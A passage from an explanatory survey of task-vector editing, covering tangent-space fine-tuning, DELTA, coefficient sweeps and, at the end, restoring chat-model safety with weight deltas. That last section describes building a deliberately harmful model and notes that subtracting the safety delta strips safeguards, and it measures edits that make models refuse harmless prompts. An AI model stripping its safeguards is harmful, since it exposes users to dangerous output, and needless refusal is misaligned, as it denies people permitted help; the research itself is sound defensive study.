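The last row of the table above comes from training the linearised model directly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this fine-tuning in the *tangent space*, because the linearised model approximates the network as a tangent line approximates a curve. Training this way recovers most of the single-task accuracy lost by linearising an already fine-tuned model, and it keeps the disentanglement error low.

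The largest gains over ordinary fine-tuning were 5.8 points for addition, with ViT-B/16, and 13.1 points for subtraction, with ViT-B/32. The gain for addition shrank to 3.4 points with ViT-L/14, the largest model, perhaps because larger networks already stay closer to their first-order expansion during fine-tuning.

To get these gains, the user has to run the linearised model as well as train it, so each output takes two to three times as long to compute. Training also needs about twice the memory. Changing the model's file is no longer enough to apply the edit, because the linearised model needs the original weights, the delta and special code. And since the method changes the fine-tuning itself, it can't improve the thousands of checkpoints that other people have already trained.

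Tangent-space fine-tuning can also produce a worse combined model than ordinary fine-tuning. For an image classifier pretrained only on labelled ImageNet pictures, adding tangent-space task vectors kept 66.1% of the specialists' accuracy, against 52.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. But the tangent-space specialists were so much weaker that the combined model scored 41.8%, against 54.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

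### Averages of features

A gentler kind of linearity does hold in ordinary fine-tuned networks. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared models that started from the same checkpoint and then learned different tasks. They averaged the weights of two such models and looked at the features, meaning the activations at each layer. The features of the averaged model were close to the average of the two models' features:

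f_ℓ( ½θ₁ + ½θ₂ ) ≈ ½ f_ℓ(θ₁) + ½ f_ℓ(θ₂)

where f_ℓ stands for the features at layer ℓ. The same held for unequal mixtures. Zhou and colleagues call this *cross-task linearity*, and checked that the two sides agreed in both direction and length. Applied to task vectors, it gives

f_ℓ( θ_pre + λ(τ₁ + τ₂) ) ≈ ½ f_ℓ( θ_pre + 2λτ₁ ) + ½ f_ℓ( θ_pre + 2λτ₂ )

A model with two task vectors added behaves like an average of two models, each with a different one of those vectors at double strength. This explains why Ilharco and colleagues found that the accuracy of combined models closely tracked that of ensembles.

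Zhou and colleagues tested whether averaged features are still useful for both tasks. They averaged the features of two fine-tuned image models at the ninth block and passed the result through the remaining layers of the *pretrained* model. The resulting model did comparably well on both tasks, whereas features from either model alone did well on only one. For subtraction, they measured how a task vector changed the features and subtracted that change from the pretrained features. Accuracy dropped sharply on that task but hardly changed on the pretraining task.

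Cross-task linearity can hold even though the linearised CLIP failed. Linearisation extrapolates in a straight line from the pretrained weights, using the slope there. Cross-task linearity starts from two models that have already been fine-tuned, non-linear effects included, and only requires the network to be approximately linear between them. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error that depends mainly on how sharply the network's output curves and on the squared distance between the two models' weights.

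They also derive a rough version of weight disentanglement from cross-task linearity, assuming that the property carries over from pair to pair. The derivation splits the combined model's output into a sum with one term per task vector, so cross-task linearity explains why the effects add. But the definition of weight disentanglement also requires each term to vanish on the other tasks' inputs, and the derivation doesn't show this.

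In small image networks, the approximation improved with more passes of pretraining and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data. The similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. This makes sense if the property concerns only whether effects add, because the effects of related tasks can add and still produce an unwanted result.

### Related, unrelated and conflicting tasks

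Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, showed how the relation between two tasks affects adding and subtracting their weight differences. They proved their results for a very small non-linear transformer, with one layer and one attention head. Current language models are much larger networks of the same type.

The tasks are equally simple. The model reads a sequence of tokens and must answer yes or no. Every task has one pattern, μ, and the right answer is "yes" if μ appears more often than its opposite, −μ. All other tokens are irrelevant. The proofs also require a wide enough network and enough training on each task.

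The relation between two tasks is then a single number, r = μ₁ · μ₂. It is positive for aligned tasks, zero for unrelated tasks and negative for conflicting ones. Li and colleagues add the first task vector at full strength and the second with a coefficient λ. They prove the following:

- The combined model does well on both tasks if r is zero or positive and λ is at least 1 − r + β, where β is a small constant. Closer tasks need less of the second vector. The possible error on the first task grows with λ.
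- If the tasks conflict, they find no λ that gives low error on both.
- The model fails on the second task while keeping the first if the tasks are unrelated and λ is zero or negative, or if they conflict and λ is negative but not too large.
- If the tasks are aligned, the guarantee for removing the second task covers only values of r that are not too close to 1, and only small coefficients that are zero or positive. Subtraction has no guarantee at all.

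"Removing" a task has a weaker meaning in these proofs than usual. An unrelated task counts as removed even at λ = 0, with nothing subtracted, because the starting weights are random and the model never knew the task. The proofs don't need pretraining because they assume the clean, separate task patterns that it would otherwise have to provide.

Li and colleagues then tested the predictions on an image model, using coloured handwritten digits. Both tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones. In the first, a digit's colour predicted the right answer 95% of the time. In the second, colour followed the same rule (aligned), the reverse rule (conflicting) or no rule (unrelated).

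| Second task | Best sum: first / second task | Best removal: first / second task |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 91.8% / 88.4% (λ = 1.4) | 95.0% / 50.3% (λ = −0.6) |
| Aligned | 95.6% / 92.5% (λ = 0.2) | 95.2% / 90.5% (λ = 0) |
| Conflicting | 79.5% / 62.5% (λ = 0.6) | 94.2% / 5.0% (λ = −1) |

The sums agree well with the theory. The removal results are less impressive than they look, because a model that judged only by colour would get almost exactly the scores in the table: about 95% on the first task, and about 50%, 90% or 5% on the second, depending on the colour rule. Subtraction probably left a model that sorts by colour, and the first task vector may well have produced such a model by itself.

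The theory also covers a new task whose pattern mixes known ones, similar to the analogies of Ilharco and colleagues. On coloured digits, adding one task vector with a coefficient of 1.2 and subtracting another with a coefficient of 0.6 gave 91.7% accuracy on a third task. The better of the two original models scored 88.1%, and direct fine-tuning scored 92.2%. Li and colleagues chose the coefficients by searching for the best accuracy on the third task, which requires labels for that task.

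They tested removal on a language model, Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book and measured how much the model's text overlapped with each book. At λ = −1, the overlap fell by 37% for the first Harry Potter book, 35% for the second and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

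So the edit removed the second Harry Potter book almost as thoroughly as its target, the first. This is convenient for removing the whole series, but someone who wants to remove one behaviour and keep a similar one faces the shared-feature problem of the three-weight model. The edit was somewhat more selective with a LoRA adapter in place of full fine-tuning, as the second book lost 24% while the first still lost 36%.

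### DELTA: linear-like behaviour in an ordinary network

Tangent-space fine-tuning produces well-separated task vectors but a slow model. In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) try to get the separation without the slow model. Their method, named DELTA (not to be confused with the general term for a weight difference), trains two copies of the network side by side on each task, a linearised "teacher" and an ordinary "student". After training, it keeps only the student's task vector for editing.

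The method works by making two additions to the usual training objective. The first requires the student to match the teacher's features in the last hidden layer. At each training step, the method scales both task vectors by the same random factor between 0.5 and 1 before comparing the features. The student therefore has to imitate the teacher throughout the second half of the path from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights, not just at the end.

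The second addition is a penalty on side effects, applied to both copies. It estimates τᵀGτ, where τ is the task vector and G is a matrix computed in advance from a large, general set of inputs. To first order, τᵀGτ is the average squared change that τ makes to the features on those inputs. A task vector with a low penalty should have little effect on the features for most unrelated inputs. Earlier methods with a similar penalty needed data or statistics from the tasks to be merged, whereas DELTA uses a sample of general pictures or web text.

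Sommariva and colleagues added the task vectors for 8 and then 14 image tasks to CLIP ViT-B/32, both with λ = 1 and with a tuned coefficient:

| Fine-tuning method | 8 tasks, λ = 1 | 8 tasks, tuned λ | 14 tasks, λ = 1 | 14 tasks, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% | 15.6% | 68.9% |
| Tangent space | 77.4% | 78.9% | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| DELTA | 88.3% | 88.3% | 85.9% | 86.0% |

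DELTA closed most of the gap to separately fine-tuned models, which averaged 92.8% on the 8 tasks and 90.2% on the 14. It also made tuning λ almost unnecessary, whereas ordinary task vectors at λ = 1 made the model perform worse than it did unedited. The best competing method on the 8 tasks, a linearised method with a penalty, reached 86.1%.

Sommariva and colleagues also tested the two methods separately. Matching the teacher alone gave 81.1% on the 8 tasks, and the penalty alone gave 84.2%. The penalty mainly limited each edit's effect to inputs from its own task, while matching the teacher mainly made the network more linear. The penalty helped more, which supports the view of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues that addition depends most on separation between tasks.

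DELTA did less well at subtraction. It lowered average accuracy on the subtracted tasks to 9.6%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, but tangent-space fine-tuning lowered it to 9.3% and the best linearised method to 2.8%. DELTA kept the most accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, though this comparison slightly favours it. The general pictures in its penalty came from the larger collection that contains ImageNet, so its training partly protected accuracy on the control task.

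The finished model runs exactly as fast as an ordinary one, but in Sommariva and colleagues' measurements, each training step took nearly four times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning and needed about twice the memory. Like tangent-space fine-tuning, DELTA cannot help someone who has only finished checkpoints.

### Evidence from language models

Apart from the Phi-1.5 test, all the numbers so far come from image classifiers. For language, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues mapped the disentanglement error of one model, T5-Base, on one pair of tasks (judging film reviews and answering science questions). They found a clear region of low error around the pretrained weights. Zhou and colleagues also observed cross-task linearity in T5, but left large language models to later work.

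Sommariva and colleagues compared ordinary and tangent-space task vectors for T5-Base on six tests of whether one sentence follows from another. With tuned coefficients, adding the ordinary vectors gave 78.2% and adding the tangent-space vectors gave 76.4%, so the tangent space's advantage in images did not carry over. DELTA reached 82.4%, compared with 85.9% for separate models and 82.5% for a competing linearised method that uses data from the other tasks. Neither of DELTA's two additions helped much alone, giving 78.5% and 78.9%.

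Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, give a newer proof that deals more directly with the architecture of language models. They show that a fine-tuned transformer approaches the first-order expansion around its pretrained weights as its layers get wider, with an error roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the width. This is reassuring for very large models, but it doesn't establish whether any particular model is wide enough, and the CLIP models evidently were not.

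Sun and Raskutti also derive weight disentanglement, but only by assuming that the two tasks are orthogonal, meaning that the gradients at one task's inputs do not overlap with those at the other's. They admit that this assumption seems quite strong, and it is close to assuming the conclusion. Their result on negation is weaker still. They subtract a task vector from the fine-tuned model, which merely restores the original model, and prove that the original does worse on the task than the fine-tuned one.

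Their experiments with GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, suggest that the assumption is stricter than necessary. They added pairs of task vectors for text-classification tasks. The combined models did well when the two vectors were nearly orthogonal, as the theory predicts, and also when the vectors were correlated.

Only one of these experiments on addition involves a chat model writing free text. Sommariva and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 once for helpfulness and once for conciseness, then added the two task vectors, varying the amount of the second. They used only the part of DELTA that matches the teacher. When a separate model scored the responses, this method traded off the two qualities about as well as tangent-space training, without the slower model that training requires. On a test of how often the combined model preferred the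 better of two responses, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning but did slightly worse than tangent-space training. They call the study preliminary, and it had no control task to show what else the edit changed.

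## How far to move along a weight difference

Every edit needs a value for the coefficient λ, and the weight difference itself doesn't determine it. The value must be large enough to change the behaviour noticeably but not so large that it breaks the model. Editors usually choose it with a sweep, in which they apply the edit at many values of λ and measure the target behaviour and some control tasks at each. They then keep the edit that does best on the target behaviour among those whose loss on the control tasks stays within a limit fixed in advance.

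### Choosing the coefficient

For images, Ilharco and colleagues swept λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. When they added task vectors, values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, but the best value varied so much between combinations that they recommend tuning λ for each one. This takes less compute than tuning a learning rate because a new λ needs no new training run. The editor must still evaluate each value, which requires test data for the target behaviour and for everything they want to protect.

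The effect of λ also depends on the length of the delta. Averaged task vectors are much shorter, and *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* found that scaling them by any λ from 0.1 to 1.9 barely changed the model.

For subtraction, Ilharco and colleagues kept the largest coefficient that the control limit allowed. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the smallest coefficient that removed the target. They subtracted the task vector for one skill at a time from a robot-control model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Coefficients of 0.75 and 1 both cut success at opening a drawer to 0%, but average success on three control skills was about 75% at the smaller coefficient and 38% at the larger one.

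Wang and colleagues then repeated the test from starting positions not used in making the choice, with all nine other skills as controls. Success stayed at 0% for the five skills that subtraction had removed. The other skills kept only 52% of their original success on average, and after one of the five edits they kept 4%. The researchers take this as a sign that control scores from the selection data are too optimistic.

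Published results may have the same problem. *Weight Weaving* (2025) points out that researchers often tune λ on the same dataset they report results on. To avoid tuning, the paper proposes pooling the weights of models edited with a range of coefficients, for example by averaging them. For plain task arithmetic, however, averaging gives exactly the same weights as a single edit at the mean coefficient, so the user still chooses λ indirectly by choosing the range.

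### Where the damage overtakes the benefit

The first-order expansion can't explain why a sweep has a best value, since it makes the benefit grow in proportion to λ without end. The next term can. Let L be a loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at what the editor wants. Then

L(θ + λτ) ≈ L(θ) + λ gᵀτ + ½λ² τᵀHτ

Here g is the gradient of the loss, and gᵀτ is its dot product with the delta. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The number τᵀHτ is the curvature of the loss along the delta.

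Take invented values: gᵀτ = −0.8, so that a small edit helps, and τᵀHτ = 1.6.

| λ | First-order term | Second-order term | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.80 | +0.80 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1.20 | +1.80 | +0.60 |

The best coefficient is −gᵀτ / τᵀHτ, which is 0.5 here. At a coefficient of 1 the edit has no net benefit, and above 1 it does net harm.

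On a control task that the model already does about as well as it can, the gradient is close to zero and only the second-order term remains. Doubling λ then roughly quadruples the damage, while the first-order benefit on the target only doubles. How soon this matters depends on the curvature. Song and Zheng describe wide, flat regions where the weights can move far with little increase in loss, and sharp regions where even a small move raises it. The formula helps explain the results of the sweep, but the sweep is still needed because measuring the curvature would also take data.

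### A sweep on molecules

In *Look the Other Way*, Özçelik, de Ruiter and Grisoni (2025) measured both effects in a language model that writes molecules as strings of characters. They pretrained it on 1.5 million drug-like molecules and fine-tuned it on 10,240 molecules with an unwanted property, such as too many rings. Then they subtracted the task vector to get molecules with the opposite property. One wrong character can make a string meaningless, so the natural control is validity, the share of 100,000 generated strings that are unique and describe a possible molecule.

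Validity fell as λ rose, from an average of 95.2% before the edit to 79.0% at λ = 0.5. For models trained on a standardised spelling of each molecule, it fell further, from 95.8% to 59.2%. The share of designs with the wanted property rose, levelled off (typically between λ = 0.30 and λ = 0.50), and then declined, as the second-order term predicts. Özçelik and colleagues suggest starting at λ = 0.30 and raising it until the success rate begins to drop.

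That advice is easy to follow in chemistry, where software can count the rings in any molecule, so evaluation data takes almost no effort to produce. Few behaviours of a chat model can be checked this way.

### A sweep on image classifiers

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, swept λ for an edit that transfers a task between image classifiers similar to CLIP. They recorded how fine-tuning changed the source model's match between sample images and class names, then solved for a change to a different model's last layer that reproduces those shifts, and subtracted it. λ scales this change as it would a task vector.

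Across 240 combinations of source, target model and task, λ = 1 lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the target task, 4.5 on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday pictures, and 6.7 on ImageNet. At λ = 0.5, the drops were 23.0 points on the target task, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Halving the coefficient therefore kept about two-thirds of the intended effect and about a quarter of the damage. This is close to what the second-order term suggests for control tasks, although that term describes loss rather than accuracy.

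For four of the six target models, Park and Cho continued to λ = 4:

| λ | Accuracy removed from target task | Lost on CIFAR-100 | Lost on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 22.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 28.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 32.9 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 42.8 | 50.0 |

Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered the target by another 10 points and the controls by 13 to 16, so in that range the edit was mostly degrading the model. Park and Cho recommend the smallest λ that removes as much of the target as the user wants.

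The choice of control task matters as much as the rule. If an editor applied Ilharco and colleagues' limit, a drop of at most 5% on the control task, to the averages in this table, λ = 0.75 would pass with CIFAR-100 as the control, but only λ = 0.5 would pass with ImageNet.

The difference is much larger for ordinary task vectors. Park and Cho also subtracted each of these from the model it came from, at λ = 1. This lowered scores by 30.1 points on the target task and only 1.6 on ImageNet, but by 13.4 on CIFAR-100. Someone who checked only ImageNet would have accepted the edit. For a chat model, the controls have to include skills that seem unrelated to the edit, such as arithmetic, because some edits to character traits damage them.

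### Why subtraction is not addition in reverse

Fine-tuning reaches λ = 1 through many small steps, each meant to lower a loss, which adjust the weights to work together on the task. Training never reaches λ = −1. The expansion shows part of the problem. Reversing the sign of λ reverses the first-order term but not the second-order term, so in the invented example a coefficient of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.20 and one of −0.5 raises it by 0.60.

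Moving away from a behaviour also doesn't specify what should replace it. A model that has become bad at predicting toxic comments may write politely or produce gibberish, and either kind of model would have a high loss on toxic text.

Park and Cho's results allow a comparison between adding and subtracting weight differences of equal size, on the same four models and eight tasks. Fine-tuning, which is the edit at λ = 1, lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by an average of 7.1 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.3. Subtracting the same weight differences lowered them by 13.4 and 1.6. Subtraction, which moves the weights in a direction they were not trained to go, thus did nearly twice as much damage on CIFAR-100 and about five times as much on ImageNet.

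Adding a weight difference isn't guaranteed to work beyond the endpoint either. Wang and colleagues started from a robot model that already had all ten skills. Subtracting one skill's vector suppressed that skill, while adding it at the same length did not. But adding several skills' vectors at a large scale made the whole model stop working, even though each vector came from successful training.

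Negation produced something like an opposite in the molecular study. The edited models' success rate was 7.4% higher than the unedited model's, but 14.1% lower than models fine-tuned on molecules with the wanted property. However, the properties were simple quantities with an obvious opposite direction, such as the number of rings. Özçelik and colleagues caution that subtracting a more complex property, such as failing to act on a disease-related protein, may not yield molecules that do act on it. Most traits of a chat model are probably more like these complex properties.

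### How much of a delta can change

A coefficient scales every entry of a delta by the same factor. In *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked which other properties of a delta matter. They altered the deltas of fine-tuned models and measured how much performance remained.

The sizes of the entries mattered little. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion weights solved 75.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Raising every entry's size to the power 0.5 or 1.5, then restoring the average size, gave 74.7% and 75.4% respectively. Shuffling the sizes between positions while leaving the signs in place still gave 70.1%, and scores on a set of science questions did not fall. It also did not matter whether the sizes followed a uniform distribution, followed a normal one, or were all identical.

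Performance fell noticeably as Tang and colleagues scaled the delta's average size away from its original value, over a range from 0.1 to 3 times that value. This scaling is the same as changing the coefficient λ, so tuning λ changes one of the few features of a delta that performance is sensitive to.

Tang and colleagues multiplied a random share p of the delta's entries by a number k, and the remaining entries by (1 − kp)/(1 − p). Setting k to 0 deletes entries, and a negative k flips their signs. Llama 3 still did reasonably well on the mathematics problems with up to 60% of the signs flipped, but the remaining entries were scaled up to compensate. If 60% of the entries change sign but keep their size, the other 40% become four times as large, so the edited delta still equals the original on average. Negation is quite different because it flips every sign, leaving no entries to compensate.

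In effect, then, the procedure keeps the delta and adds random noise to it. To estimate the harm, Tang and colleagues expand the loss to second order around the fine-tuned model. The first-order term averages out to zero. The expected second-order term is proportional to what they call the *editing intensity*:

I = p/(1 − p) · (1 − k)²

Their derivation implies that I is also the expected squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the delta. Llama 3's performance on the mathematics problems barely dropped up to I = 2, where the noise is about 1.4 times as long as the delta. Random changes of that size seem to do less harm than changing the overall scale, presumably because the loss changes little in most random directions.

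They also split the problems by difficulty:

| Change to the delta | I | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.8% | 78.4% | 58.6% |
| Delete 50% of entries | 1 | 90.2% | 78.6% | 58.2% |
| Delete 90% of entries | 9 | 85.4% | 66.1% | 46.6% |
| Flip 90% of signs, at half size | 20.25 | 33.3% | 13.2% | 4.3% |

Performance fell first on hard problems, so an easy control task may not reveal the damage. From the lightest to the heaviest edit in the table, the share of wrong answers that reflected a misunderstanding of the whole problem rose from 24% to 52%, and the share that broke down into repetition rose from 6% to 17%.

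The threshold of 2 is not a general safety limit. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 fell only from 91.3% to 86.7% under the heaviest of these edits. Tang and colleagues present the analysis as a qualitative explanation, not a precise predictor, especially at high intensity. It also concerns random changes near a trained endpoint, so it doesn't establish how far to subtract.

### One coefficient or many

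When an edit scales several task vectors by a single λ, a value that helps some tasks can badly hurt others. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) adds eight task vectors to a CLIP model with one shared coefficient and gets the best average accuracy at λ = 0.2. Raising λ to 0.5 improves accuracy by 1.4 points on handwritten digits and 6.4 on house numbers, but lowers it by 40.0 points on scene recognition.

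An editor can instead give a separate coefficient to each task vector, or to each layer of each task vector. For eight vectors and a 12-layer model, that means choosing 8 or 96 numbers instead of one. Ilharco and colleagues used a single coefficient because the number of combinations to search grows so fast. With 21 candidate values, one coefficient takes 21 evaluations, while trying every combination of eight takes about 38 billion.

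Researchers therefore fit the extra coefficients by gradient training, which makes the method less simple and requires data at the time of the edit. The extra coefficients also make it easier to overfit a small sample, as full fine-tuning did in the experiments in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*.

The data used to fit the coefficients need not have labels. *AdaMerging* (2023) fits coefficients per task or per layer on unlabelled test inputs, by making the merged model's predictions more confident. It still needs inputs from every task, and a confident prediction can be wrong. *Expert Merging* (2025) fits coefficients per layer with a penalty that restrains them. In tests on one language model and two models that also take images, its average scores were highest with only 5 or 10 unlabelled samples, and more samples added little or made the results slightly worse. With such a penalty, fitting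 a coefficient for each layer can require very few examples.

Labels can still improve accuracy when there are many tasks. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) tested plain task arithmetic on 50 tasks, with one coefficient per task vector learned from labelled data. Accuracy averaged 62.6%, compared with 59.6% for the paper's own weighting method, which uses the same labels. The gain came from a single run, and learning the coefficients required gradient training through the merged model with all 50 task vectors in the graphics processor's memory at once.

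## Restoring safety and changing personality with weight differences

A stored delta can also work on other models derived from the same base, as Lin and colleagues showed by moving instruction-following between releases of Llama. Song and Zheng describe Chat Vector, a similar method for transfer between languages. The method subtracts an English base model from its chat version, then adds the difference to a copy of the base model further pretrained in another language. Researchers have also tried to transfer safety and personality this way, which are both much harder to measure than accuracy.

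### A safety delta from a deliberately harmful model

Fine-tuning often weakens a chat model's safety training, even when the new data is harmless. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on five ordinary datasets: instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming tasks, and school mathematics. GPT-4 judged about 2% of the model's answers to a set of harmful questions unsafe before fine-tuning, and an average of 34% after fine-tuning with LoRA adapters.

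Their repair is called RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". It assumes that fine-tuning made two changes at once:

θ_ft = θ_chat + τ_task − c·δ_safe

Here τ_task is the useful change, δ_safe is a change that makes the model safer, and c is the amount of safety lost. Adding λδ_safe to the fine-tuned model gives

θ_new = θ_chat + τ_task − (c − λ)·δ_safe

The repair is exact when λ equals c. If λ is larger than c, the edit makes the model more cautious than it was originally, and the model may start to refuse harmless requests.

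The obvious source for δ_safe is the chat model minus the model before safety training. But developers usually train for safety and helpfulness together, so that difference would contain both. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore trained the safety out instead:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the chat model on English instructions, asked it harmful questions, and kept 100 questions that it had answered unsafely, along with its answers.
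2. They fine-tuned the original chat model on these 100 pairs, which gave a harmful model, θ_harm.
3. They computed δ_safe = θ_chat − θ_harm.
4. They added half of it (λ = 0.5) to each of the five fine-tuned models.

The safety delta is thus the task vector for harmful answers with its sign reversed, and RESTA is negation applied to a relative of the model that supplied the vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues made one delta for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and reused each across all five datasets. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers:

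| Benchmark | Original chat model | LoRA fine-tuning | With safety delta | Full fine-tuning | With safety delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

The 100 training questions came from CATQA, a set of 550 questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote, so the other three benchmarks are fairer tests. The edit restored most of the lost safety on those benchmarks too. It worked less well in other languages. For two models fine-tuned with LoRA, unsafe answers fell from 54% to 27% on a Vietnamese translation of CATQA and from 55% to 38% on a Chinese one. The original chat model's rates were 10% and 15%.

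The repair seemed to do little harm to task performance. Scores on the five fine-tuned tasks fell by at most about 1.2 points, and the mathematics score of the fully fine-tuned model rose slightly. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test whether the repaired models refused harmless requests. They also left out answers that GPT-4's content filter blocked, so the safety scores may not reflect some of the worst answers.

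### Later tests of RESTA

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on four models, each fine-tuned on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on biomedical questions (PubMedQA). They could not get the original 100 pairs, so they trained their harmful models on other public datasets. A safety classifier checked the responses to a set of harmful prompts, and "unsafe" in the table is the share of responses it flagged.

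| Model and task | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With RESTA | Unsafe after fine-tuning | With RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, mathematics | 22.7% | 27.4% | 24.9% | 27.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2, biomedical | 55.2% | 72.6% | 57.1% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 73.8% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 28.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1, biomedical | 74.4% | 78.8% | 75.7% | 23.5% | 10.3% |
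| Qwen 2, mathematics | 58.4% | 70.1% | 60.7% | 25.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen 2, biomedical | 73.6% | 79.6% | 75.8% | 26.0% | 18.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, mathematics | 54.6% | 77.0% | 56.3% | 22.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, biomedical | 73.2% | 78.8% | 74.2% | 20.2% | 15.7% |

RESTA more than halved the unsafe responses of the Llama models but removed less than a third of those of the Qwen models. On a second set of harmful prompts, it slightly raised the biomedical Qwen 2 model's rate of unsafe responses, from 13.2% to 14.8%. It also erased more than half of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning in all eight cases, and at least 80% in five of them.

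RESTA's results on the Qwen models look even weaker next to a simpler baseline. Djuhera and colleagues also mixed the original instruction-tuned weights back into each fine-tuned model, which partly undoes the fine-tuning. This kept more task accuracy than adding RESTA's safety delta in all eight cases, and on the Qwen models it also left fewer unsafe responses.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from how the settings were chosen. In the sweep on Qwen 2, plain addition of the delta kept accuracy close to that of the fine-tuned model but restored little safety. Deleting random entries of the delta before adding it restored more safety but lowered accuracy more.

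Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, found that RESTA worked better on Qwen than on Llama, the reverse of what the earlier results suggest. They built their safety delta from 500 harmful pairs and tested it on models that refused very little after fine-tuning. On a news classification task, RESTA raised Qwen 2.5's refusal rate for one set of harmful requests from 9% to 99% with no loss of accuracy. On a harder classification task, it raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate only from 4% to 33%, while accuracy fell from 63% to 25%. The outcome seems to depend more on the harmful data, fine-tuning and coefficient than on the model family.

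LSSF runs 128 harmful questions and refusals through the safe model, finds the few directions in which each layer's activations vary most, and keeps only the part of the safety delta that acts along them. On the task where RESTA failed with Llama 3.1, LSSF gave a 100% refusal rate and 64% accuracy.

A separate experiment supports the idea that much of a safety delta has little to do with safety. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 extra safety training, which raised its refusal rate from 87% to 98% but lowered its instruction-following score from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the filtered part of that weight difference to the original model also produced a 98% refusal rate, with an instruction-following score of 81.9.

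The most realistic test so far comes from Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They applied one RESTA delta, again with λ = 0.5, to eight public relatives of the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 Instruct, most of them fine-tuned by outsiders for purposes such as programming or calling software tools. They scored each model from 0 to 100, with higher always better:

| Version | Safety | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless prompts | General ability |
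|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Eight public models, average | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| With Han and Takahashi's edit | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

RESTA restored average safety to its original level without making the models refuse more harmless prompts. SafetyLock, which steers activations, improved safety as much but made the models refuse many more harmless prompts. Han and Takahashi's own edit, which they build from an activation direction, improved safety the most but made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless prompts.

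These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the labels. Three language models voted on each response, and all three agreed on only 22%. When Han and Takahashi rescored the same responses with one judge at a time, the measured effect of their own edit on safety sometimes changed sign. The general ability scores are also so low that damage would be hard to detect.

So RESTA is still useful as a partial repair that takes little compute, but it is not the "no-cost" one that Bhardwaj and colleagues described. Competing methods generally report better results in their own tests. SafeMERGE changes only the layers whose updates have drifted from a safe direction, blending in layers from a model with extra safety training. In all eight cases, its accuracy was at most half a point below the fine-tuned model's, and 7.5% to 11.1% of its responses were unsafe. *Curvature-Aware Safety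 Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports 1.5% harmful responses for Qwen 2.5. An earlier method, *Safety Arithmetic* (2024), edits both weights and activations. It lowered the success rate of harmful requests to Llama 2 from 42.4% to 11.8%, compared with 24.9% for a version that removed a harmful direction with a task vector. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes a common trade-off in earlier defences, which tend to reduce task performance, need extra data or restore too little safety.

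Song and Zheng warn that subtracting a safety vector can remove a model's safeguards. Subtracting RESTA's delta does this by construction, since θ_chat − δ_safe is exactly the harmful model. Song and Zheng add that safety restored by merging may be more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) than safety from direct training. Han and Takahashi used only fixed prompts, so their scores can't confirm or rule this out.

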